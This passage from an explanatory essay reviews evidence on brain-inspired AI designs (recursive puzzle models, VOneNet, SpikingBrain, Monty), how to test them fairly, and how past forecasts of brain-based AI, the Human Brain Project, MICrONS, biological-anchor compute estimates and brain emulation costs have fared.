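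Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the slow module is the planner by replacing either the slow or the fast state with one from a different puzzle and checking how the answer changed. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution, as Wang and colleagues would expect. In mazes, swapping the fast state from the fourth pass onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the end. The modules' roles therefore differed between the two tasks, even though each module ran at the same speed in both.

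The most careful comparison of the modules is in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026), which matched the number of parameters and kept the rest of the training the same. A single shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life. The two performed almost identically on arithmetic.

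Ordinary training choices made a far bigger difference. On arithmetic problems with larger answers than any in training, accuracy was 17.88 percent when corrections passed through one set of updates and 71.16 percent when they passed through another set of the same size. A researcher who adopted a brain-inspired architecture and changed the training at the same time could easily credit the architecture with a gain that came from the training.

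In November 2026, however, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found good evidence for one part of the original idea. Their model, STRM, has one state and one loop. Each number in the state changes at its own fixed rate, a:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network output

When a is 1, the new output replaces the old value. When a is 1/49, the slowest rate, the value moves only about 2 percent of the way towards each new output, so an output still has more than half its initial weight thirty updates later. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers, so the faster half can serve as working memory.

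Glass and colleagues gave STRM and TRM the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, and carefully tuned TRM as well. Each model's best version got these scores:

| Puzzles | TRM | STRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 88.3% | 92.1% |
| Six types of pencil puzzle | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Maze-Hard | 94.5% | 94.2% |

By the end of training on Sudoku, TRM's score had fallen to 77.3 percent and STRM's only to 91.2 percent. The team then removed STRM's features one at a time. Without the averaging, STRM's final score was 55.0 percent. With averaging at a single rate, the score was 81.9 percent, so using several rates added about nine points.

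This suggests that a system can benefit from working at several speeds, but not that it needs separate modules for planning and detail. The gain doesn't depend on biology either. Glass and colleagues argue that slow updates help by stopping the network from memorising its training puzzles, and engineers had used networks with several speeds long before HRM.

### Does the hierarchy help larger models?

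All these models are tiny, and a hierarchy might become more useful as they grow. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers to TRM made it worse, probably because it had too little training data. *Mela* (2026) cites this as a limit on scaling and brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience to overcome it. But a model that memorises 1,000 puzzles might also improve with more puzzles, so TRM's failure to scale doesn't necessarily mean it needs a hierarchy.

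Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text in May, a language model with the two-speed design and one billion parameters. The company says it needed a thousandth of the training text that leading models need. That would be a huge saving if the design caused it, but Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes the training data as structured public datasets, and well-chosen data can also reduce how much a model needs. Comparing HRM-Text with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same text with the same computation, could separate these causes, which a comparison with leading models can't do.

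### Did a model of the visual cortex make networks more robust?

Biology seemed to help much more clearly in VOneNet. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to make image networks less likely to fail when someone changes a picture in ways that people barely notice. They replaced the first stage of several networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1) and trained the rest in the usual way.

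The V1 model has three main parts. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, in proportions taken from recordings in monkeys. Its units imitate the simple and complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel described. Simple cells respond to a stripe in one position, while complex cells tolerate small shifts. The model also adds random noise that grows with a unit's activity, as noise does in real neurons.

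For ResNet-50, the team reported these accuracies:

| Test images | Ordinary network | With the V1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Altered to fool the network | 16.4% | 51.1% |

The headline result was an 18-point rise in the average for the last two rows, but nearly all of that came from images altered by an attacker. The gain was about one point on ordinary degraded images, and the network got worse on unaltered images. When the team removed parts of the V1 model, taking out the noise reduced the network's resistance to attack the most.

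That suggests a simpler explanation. A network that trains with random noise near its input has to learn features that survive small changes, which are what an attacker relies on. Engineers had already used random noise as a defence for this reason. The noise in VOneNet follows a pattern found in neurons, but the benefit may not depend on that pattern.

Networks that learned from recordings of neurons showed a similar effect. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures while also matching how similarly the visual cortex of mice responded to different pictures, which made the networks more robust. In 2023 a team including several of the same researchers reported that this was probably because the networks relied more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail. Blurring pictures before they reached a network also protected it from attacks and some kinds of degradation,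 without any need for neural recordings, although the team presented blurring as only part of the explanation.

Biology may still help make networks more robust. In 2025 Lucas Piper, Arlindo Oliveira and Marques put a model of the retina and the thalamus, which process visual signals before they reach the cortex, in front of the V1 model. The combination beat an ordinary network by about nine percentage points on a broad set of robustness tests. It also improved networks trained on artificially varied pictures, a standard way to increase robustness, so it added a benefit beyond that method's. Researchers could test whether the biological details matter by comparing this front end with one that has the same amount of blur and noise but arbitrary filters.

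### Spiking language models

The best-known recent language model that uses spikes, or brief pulses, is SpikingBrain, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025. The team reported that the smaller version, with about seven billion parameters, could begin answering a four-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than a standard transformer.

This speed-up came from a change in the model's attention, not from the spikes. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, and the team replaced it with forms that need far less computation on long texts. Other engineers use similar forms of attention in models without spikes.

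SpikingBrain also started as an ordinary transformer, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than learning language from scratch as a spiking network. The team converted it and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the converted model scored about 66 percent and the original about 74. The result shows that a model that uses spikes and a less computationally demanding form of attention can keep most of what an ordinary model has learned.

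The spikes are meant to save energy. SpikingBrain rounds a unit's output to a whole number and represents it as that many spikes, so an output of 3 becomes three spikes and an output of 0 becomes none. About 69 percent of the possible spikes did not occur. A neuromorphic chip could save a lot of energy this way, but the team trained and ran the model on conventional graphics processors and only estimated the savings.

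A count of three spikes carries the same information as the number 3, so the fairest comparison for a spiking model is the same model using ordinary rounded numbers on a chip that skips zeros. If the two are equally accurate and use the same energy, the saving comes from rounding and having few active units, and the spikes provide no extra benefit. Comparing spikes with full-precision numbers would exaggerate their benefit.

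### Monty and the cortical column

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, has gone further than any of these teams in building a system around a theory of the cortex. Its software, Monty, is made up of modules based on cortical columns. Each module receives input from a small sensor moving over an object and records what the sensor detects at each location in a reference frame. Several modules can vote on what the object is.

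In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested how well Monty could identify 77 household objects and their orientations in a simulated environment. Monty learned with far less data and computation than vision transformers, and it could add new objects without forgetting old ones. Comparisons between versions of Monty showed that it needed fewer movements to recognise an object when its modules voted, and also when it moved its sensor to the place that would best distinguish the remaining possibilities.

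Comparisons between versions of Monty are better evidence than comparisons with a vision transformer, because they change one feature at a time. Monty and a vision transformer differ in almost everything, including how they sense and store objects. Monty keeps a separate three-dimensional model of each object, so learning about a mug can't damage its model of a hammer. A conventional robotics program that stores a set of points for each object and looks for the best match would have the same advantage.

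Monty's abilities are also narrow so far. Quickly recognising 77 rigid objects fits Hawkins's theory well, but it is far from the general intelligence the theory is supposed to explain. To use Monty as evidence that the cortex runs one general algorithm, researchers would need to show that the same modules can learn tasks less like handling objects, such as language or arithmetic.

### What does a fair test need?

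A fair test gives both systems the same amount of computation, in training and in use. Matching parameter counts isn't enough when a network loops, because it uses each parameter many times. HRM and ARC Prize's transformer were the same size, but HRM did more computation on each pass. The procedure for producing an answer can add further computation. On ARC-AGI, HRM solved 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and submitted its two most common answers. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) similarly ask how much of TRM's score comes from its architecture, from computation at test time or from assumptions specific to the puzzles.

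The control also needs as much tuning as the biological system. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's published maze score was low partly because of faulty training data. TRM's software made extra mazes by rotating and reflecting the originals along with their solutions. Many mazes have several shortest paths, and the altered solutions no longer followed the rule used to choose among them. With consistent solutions, TRM's best score rose from 85.3 to about 94.5 percent. If Glass and colleagues had compared STRM with the published score, they would have reported a nine-point gain on mazes instead of a tie.

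Small differences in score are convincing only with enough puzzles and training runs. STRM's lead of 0.5 points over TRM on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to less than one puzzle out of 120. Retraining from a different random start can also change a score. In the experiments by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, a basic model's accuracy on the Game of Life typically varied by about three points from run to run. After they made the training more stable, it varied by only about 0.1 points, so they could have detected a much smaller effect.

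Removing one feature at a time shows what that feature adds to a particular system, but it may add more or less in another. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed one of TRM's two states, the score fell by more than 15 points. Glass and colleagues later built a better model with only one state, which showed that the second wasn't necessary. Slow averaging could serve the same purpose. Researchers who remove a feature should therefore also test whether retuning the system or adding a simple substitute makes up for the loss.

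Finally, the test needs a control that is just as complex but not biological. Adding any new component can help by giving a network more capacity, by adding noise or by making it harder to memorise the training data. Possible controls for the systems described here are:

| Biological feature | Non-biological control |
|---|---|
| HRM's fast and slow modules | Two modules that update equally often |
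| VOneNet's model of V1 | Arbitrary filters with the same blur and noise |
| SpikingBrain's pulses | Ordinary whole numbers with as many zeros |
| Monty's cortical columns | A standard program that matches stored 3D shapes |

Researchers also have to decide in advance what a failure would mean. Etter notes a long history of failed attempts to put principles from neuroscience into AI, and suggests that the failures often reflect limits in our understanding of the brain. That may well be true, but researchers could explain any failure this way and keep the research programme going, as Lakatos described.

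STRM would be a good place to apply these rules, because the nine-point gain from its spread of speeds came from a controlled experiment. Its rates run from 1 to 1/49 in equal ratios, and Glass and colleagues did not take them from brain recordings. Researchers could compare these rates with a spread measured in the cortex and a random spread over the same range. If all three do equally well, having several speeds is useful, but matching the brain's particular speeds adds no benefit.

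## How long were brain-based routes expected to take, and what happened?

For decades, people have predicted when brain-based AI would arrive, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The best-known forecasters include the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne. Legg, Hassabis and Hawkins also made forecasts.

| Forecaster | Route | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
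|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Reverse-engineering the brain | Software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s | Capable software exists, but it came from another route |
| Markram, 2009 | Detailed simulation | A human brain in ten years | Missed |
| Experts whom Legg asked, 2009 | Understanding how the brain learns from reward | Within ten years | Right in outline |
| Legg, 2009 | Machine learning guided by hints from the brain | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 | Depends on the definition |
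| Hassabis, 2010 | Emulation | At least 50 years | Holding so far |
| Hawkins, 2014 | Theory of the neocortex | Deep learning will be a dead end | Wrong so far |

### Dates for understanding the brain

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that brain scanning and computing were both improving exponentially. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge conversing with it couldn't tell it from a person. Language models can already pass for people in many short conversations, so that date may turn out to be right. But these models learned from text, not brain scans, so their success isn't evidence that Kurzweil's route works.

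Researchers at a 2006 conference for AI's 50th anniversary were more doubtful about understanding the brain. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) published the answers. Of 89 respondents, 5 said people already did and 11 said they would within ten years. Another 26 chose "100 years or more", and 19 said never. The first 16 were wrong, since neuroscientists still often can't say what a region of the visual system computes.

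In 2009, Legg asked a narrower question, about how reinforcement learning works in the brain. Leading experts told Legg they already had a good idea and would understand it within ten years. The basic theory, that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward, has held up well. But in 2020, just after the ten years ended, mouse experiments by Dabney and colleagues changed an important part of it by showing that the neurons don't all learn the same average. Legg also expected neuroscientists to find out within a year or so which of three variants of temporal-difference learning the brain uses, but that took much longer.

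In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely date for human-level AI, with an average of 2028 and a 90 percent range from 2018 to 2036. A commenter objected that the range was too narrow because Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and cognitive science, strongly disagreed. Legg also predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived when it did, which makes the forecast hard to score when the AI of 2026 can solve open problems in mathematics but can't make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

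The route Legg predicted is easier to judge than the timing. Legg expected machine learning to provide a substitute for the cortex within ten years. This was broadly right, although Legg's list of methods included deep belief networks and slow feature analysis but not transformers. In 2011 Legg also predicted that a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned, would appear within eight years. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It was a single network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it had no hearing.

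Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library that emulation-style work, such as Blue Brain and IBM's neuromorphic chip project SyNAPSE, was "at least 50 years away" from general AI, which means 2060 at the earliest. Only success before then could prove him wrong, and nobody has emulated a human brain. He preferred to look for the brain's algorithms, but gave no date for that route in the interview.

Hawkins's clearest prediction was that deep learning would be another dead end, as he told The Register in 2014. It has gone much further than he expected, though he could still argue that it will stop short of general intelligence. He was vague about his own route in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), where he wrote that he expected truly intelligent machines to transform life later this century.

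### The Human Brain Project

In 2006 Markram said that Blue Brain was "probably going to outlive all of us" (Fitzgerald, *Mind over matter*, 2006). But three years later he told an audience in Oxford that he could simulate the human brain within ten years. On the tenth anniversary of that claim, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that he had not done so.

Researchers also disagreed about what would count as simulating a brain. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, overtaking groups that were still working on mice. Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to IBM, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* IBM's program had about as many neurons as a cat's cortex, but the neurons were very simple and the program didn't behave like a cat. If such a program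 counts as a simulated brain, a forecaster could meet almost any deadline by simplifying the neurons.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes. According to the World Economic Forum, the project aimed to build a computer simulation of the human brain, with a grant of more than €1 billion over ten years and researchers in 80 institutions. Many scientists had objected before the decision. Smithsonian Magazine's *Building a Human Brain* reports that they thought the simulation wouldn't work or would be as hard to understand as the brain itself, and feared it would take over neuroscience.

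In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and the new leaders shifted its focus to building shared tools. It ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million, without having simulated a human brain. Its researchers had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing platform called EBRAINS and personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery, and had developed two neuromorphic systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS.

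Blue Brain came closest to Markram's original plan in 2015, when it published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

At least one AI method did come out of the Human Brain Project. In 2020 Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues, with some of their funding from the project, published e-prop, a learning rule for spiking networks with feedback loops. Each connection keeps a fading record of its recent activity, and the neuron receives a separate signal about how well the network is doing. E-prop combines the two to calculate an approximate correction to the connection without running backwards through time, which suits neuromorphic chips. But e-prop came from mathematical work on learning rather than from a simulated brain, and developers of leading language models still use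 backpropagation.

The project's record is therefore strong evidence against Markram's timetable. It is only weak evidence against looking for the brain's algorithms, because the project's founders set out to reproduce the brain in detail and its later leaders mostly built tools. *In Silico*, a 2021 commentary on large brain projects, argues that a detailed model without realistic connections may provide little insight, and that a wiring map can mislead if it leaves out the properties of the cells. On this view, a full understanding requires the algorithm as well as the circuit that runs it.

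### MICrONS

The US programme Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) was a much more direct test of whether brain data can guide the search for algorithms. It came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA describes the programme's aim as revolutionizing machine learning by "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain".

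The plan had three steps:

1. Record the activity of neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos.
2. Slice the same tissue and map its wiring with electron microscopes.
3. Use the results to design better learning algorithms.

*The Brain Observatory Storage Service and Database (BossDB)*, which describes the programme's data system, says the map was meant to "constrain machine learning architectures". This aim was close to the pruning argument, and the programme had about $100 million in funding. Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* names David Cox of Harvard as one of the three team leaders. Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon University led another team, with $12 million over five years, and Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine led the third.

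Nextgov's *Scouting new vistas in mind-machine connections* (2016) reported that Sandia National Laboratories would test algorithms from the programme's teams over the next five years. The goal was an AI system that could recognise and classify unfamiliar objects.

The first two steps succeeded. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published in April 2025, presents recordings from about 75,000 neurons and a map with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Anyone can use the data. The paper's summary of the results lists no AI method. IARPA's *MICrONS*, a summary from January 2022, describes the programme in the past tense, but its algorithms were still only "expected" to reach human-like performance.

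Some AI methods did come from the teams. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues made neural networks more robust by matching them to the visual cortex of mice, and Tolias's group did part of that work. But the method used recordings of neurons rather than the wiring map.

One of the programme's main discoveries also shows why a fact about wiring may not help engineers. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even when they are in different areas. The researchers also trained artificial networks with feedback loops on a simple classification task, and the networks developed the same pattern by themselves. If most networks that learn such tasks do this, engineers don't need to build the rule in, and it can't help them choose between those networks.

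MICrONS has probably gained more from AI than it has contributed. The project's researchers trained a large network on its recordings, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* shows that the network can predict how neurons respond to kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Engineers introduced the transformer in 2017, a year after the MICrONS teams started, and had built large language models long before the project's full results appeared. The map may still lead to a useful algorithm, but anyone who had waited for it before choosing an architecture would have missed most of the progress in AI since 2016.

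### Which routes did experts favour?

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of researchers in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited about 550 people, and 170 replied. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked:

| Approach | Share who chose it |
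|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

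Today's language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which all came slightly below computational neuroscience in the survey. But neural networks trailed neuroscience by only about four people. Respondents didn't have to rank the approaches or choose between them, so the survey doesn't show that experts preferred brain-based algorithms to the methods that later succeeded.

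The groups differed significantly only on whole-brain emulation. Of the 72 respondents from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 percent chose it, compared with none of the 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The conference group therefore cast about 33 of the option's 49 votes, so the overall figure of 29 percent mostly reflects who answered. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes a similar criticism of the survey's dates, since people who attend such conferences may be inclined to expect early success.

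The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. Supporters of brain-based routes evidently didn't think their choice would make much difference to the timetable.

### Using the brain to estimate computation

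Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computation AI needs. Their forecasts don't assume that AI will use the brain's algorithms, so they can be right even if studying the brain never leads to a better design. The most influential of these forecasts is "Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors", a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The research group Epoch AI explains that the method treats computation as the main bottleneck in AI progress.

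Cotra's method works like this:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Each estimate, or anchor, starts from a biological quantity.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, from the price of chips and their willingness to spend.
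4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount, and average the results over the anchors.

The lifetime anchor starts with Cotra's central estimate for the brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Cotra expected machines to learn much less efficiently than people, which raised the anchor's typical requirement to about 10²⁸. The estimate for the brain is uncertain, and Shashua's, at 10 to 50 petaflops, is 10 to 50 times as large.

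Other anchors are based on how much experience a network about as powerful as the brain would need. That depends heavily on how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If each piece of feedback takes a day instead of a second, training takes 86,400 times as much computation. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed during evolution. Nearly all of it comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, because there are so many of them.

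Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved the 50 percent date to 2040.

A later post on the same blog, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that the method worked well apart from one of its inputs. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox of a later version of the model. The forecasters had expected effective computation, which counts both computation and how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Each year, training runs used 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms became about three times as efficient, whereas Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent.

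The assumed growth rate changes the forecast by about ten years. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's average requirement was roughly a trillion times that. If effective computation grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, it would increase a trillionfold in about 22 years, by 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it would do so in less than 12 years, by about 2032. Cotra's middle date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large.

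The mistake was in how fast Cotra expected algorithms to improve, and had nothing to do with the brain. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that engineers can improve more easily on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. Later research found that algorithms instead improve faster on difficult tasks, where more of the possible improvements remain. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

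### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand the problem, and their understanding can change suddenly.

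Yudkowsky also pointed to Platt's law, the claim that forecasters always put powerful AI about 30 years away. Cotra's 2052 was 32 years away. *Bio Anchors* mentions that Vernor Vinge, in a 1993 speech, chose 2023, which was 30 years away. The median for Müller and Bostrom's respondents was about 27 years away. Legg's most likely date was an exception, at only about 15 years away. The pattern is a good reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the date feels reasonable, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

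Events since 2021 have supported Yudkowsky's conclusion more than his reasons. He expected AI well before 2050 because he thought either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better. By 2026, most forecasts for AI's arrival ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But Astral Codex Ten notes that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed. Crox put the observed growth rates into the later version of the model and got a prediction of general AI in 2030.

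Yudkowsky could reply that algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year is the kind of change he had in mind, since it comes from better understanding and can't be inferred from the brain. He would be partly right, because the efficiency gains were much larger than Cotra expected. But they were also steady enough to measure, and forecasters who measured them correctly would have made much more accurate predictions.

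### How much computation did the models of 2026 use?

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), this total includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

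That is at most a hundredth of Cotra's lifetime anchor and a billionth of the average requirement. But both requirements assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for six years, it rose 729-fold, so 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. This is more than the lifetime anchor but still over a million times less than the average. The comparison would hardly change even if the largest models used several times as much computation as Kaplan's figure.

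Kaplan's figure also suggests that computation grew more slowly than the review of Cotra's forecast assumed. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ operations would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ by 2026, at least twice what most of these Claude models used. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Some of these gains come after initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Further reinforcement learning can produce this kind of improvement.

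Cotra was forecasting AI that transforms the economy, which takes more than passing exams or proving theorems, so we can't yet tell from these figures which anchor was closest. If developers build such AI within a few years, using perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computation as they do now, the lifetime anchor will have been a fairly good guide and the larger anchors far too high.

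## What would set the pace of a brain-based route from here?

How long a brain-based route takes depends mostly on its slowest step, so a bigger budget or a faster computer makes little difference if it speeds up a different step. Emulation needs data that only experiments on brain tissue can supply, whereas finding the brain's algorithms mainly requires understanding what the brain is doing.

### The four steps of emulation

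To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, measure its activity, model its cells and run the finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete wiring maps of several worms and fruit flies. The largest dense map of a mouse brain is still the cubic millimetre from MICrONS, about 0.2 percent of the brain. A human sample of about the same size contains roughly 16,000 identified neurons, of which people have fully checked only 104.

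To map a brain's neurons, researchers slice the tissue, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace the neurons from slice to slice. The software sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, and people have to find the mistakes. This checking, called proofreading, takes the most labour. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), it takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so proofreading them all by hand would keep at least 1.4 million people busy for a year, at 2,000 hours each.

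Schons, who led the project behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, thinks three recent methods will largely solve this problem. Google's PATHFINDER uses a neural network that learned what real neurons look like from thousands of verified examples, and it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to up to 20 times its normal size, so researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes. E11 Bio, a non-profit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which helps software tell neighbouring neurons apart.

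Measuring activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, but the best recordings cover about half of them, for a few minutes, in worms that can't move. When the worm crawls freely, researchers can follow less than a third. In mice, they can record about a million neurons roughly 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons's target is to record all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which would give 14 billion measurements a second, or 700 times as many. Recording a human brain at the same rate would give 17.2 trillion.

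More money may not close this gap. Microscopes can't see neurons deep inside a mammal's brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Researchers can image preserved tissue for as long as they need, but they can't do that with a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning to predict activity from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the method to larger brains.

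Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google have begun to collect the necessary data from a larval zebrafish. They recorded the activity of 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The work took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the wiring map to be ready in 2026.

Nobody knows whether such data will be enough to predict activity in a larger brain. The 50 models of the fly's visual system had identical wiring and learned the same task, yet some detected motion in different ways. Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off and watch how the others respond, because several models often fit passive recordings equally well.

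The third step, modelling the cells, depends on data from the first two. Schons estimates that even a fairly simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 values to set. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, using the real wiring. When they fed it signals for sugar, activity spread through it much as it does in a real fly, and the model also reproduced part of the grooming circuit. But most of the model's neurons were inactive, and it couldn't fly or learn. An emulation that can't learn would be of limited use as AI, and researchers still have to find out which biological details learning requires.

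Running the model is probably the easiest step. Researchers at Fudan University have already simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, mainly because the processors had to wait for data from one another. It was also a poor copy of a brain, because the researchers had inferred its wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show individual cells. Schons estimates that with better hardware, a basic simulation would need about 20 processors for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain.

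Measuring activity therefore looks like the slowest step for any mammal, unless researchers find a reliable way to infer it. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. These dates are optimistic, and Schons says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so human emulation could arrive anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

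### What would a complete map cost?

The cost of a wiring map is the cost per neuron multiplied by the number of neurons:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, so the price has halved roughly every five years. Schons uses $1 billion as a realistic budget for a whole map, which allows about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. At its past rate of decline, the price would fall from $100 to $10 in about 17 years and to one cent in about 70.

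Automatic proofreading could bring the price down much sooner. Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, but also cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for a whole mouse brain, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The report estimated imaging at only $200 million to $300 million. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving applied to the whole brain and costs fell in proportion, proofreading would cost about $90 million to $260 million. With imaging, the total would be about $290 million to $560 million, or $4 to $8 per neuron, mostly for imaging.

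A mouse map would then be affordable, but a human one would still cost about $350 billion to $690 billion. Schons is more optimistic and sees a path to a mouse map in about five years for $100 million. Schons multiplies that cost by 1,000 to estimate about $100 billion for the first human map at current equipment prices. That is more than the tens of billions Schons allows for the entire first human emulation, so the emulation budget already depends on equipment becoming much cheaper.

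### Byrnes's shortcut

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks people who want the brain's algorithms can skip most of this work. He argued this in 2020 in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

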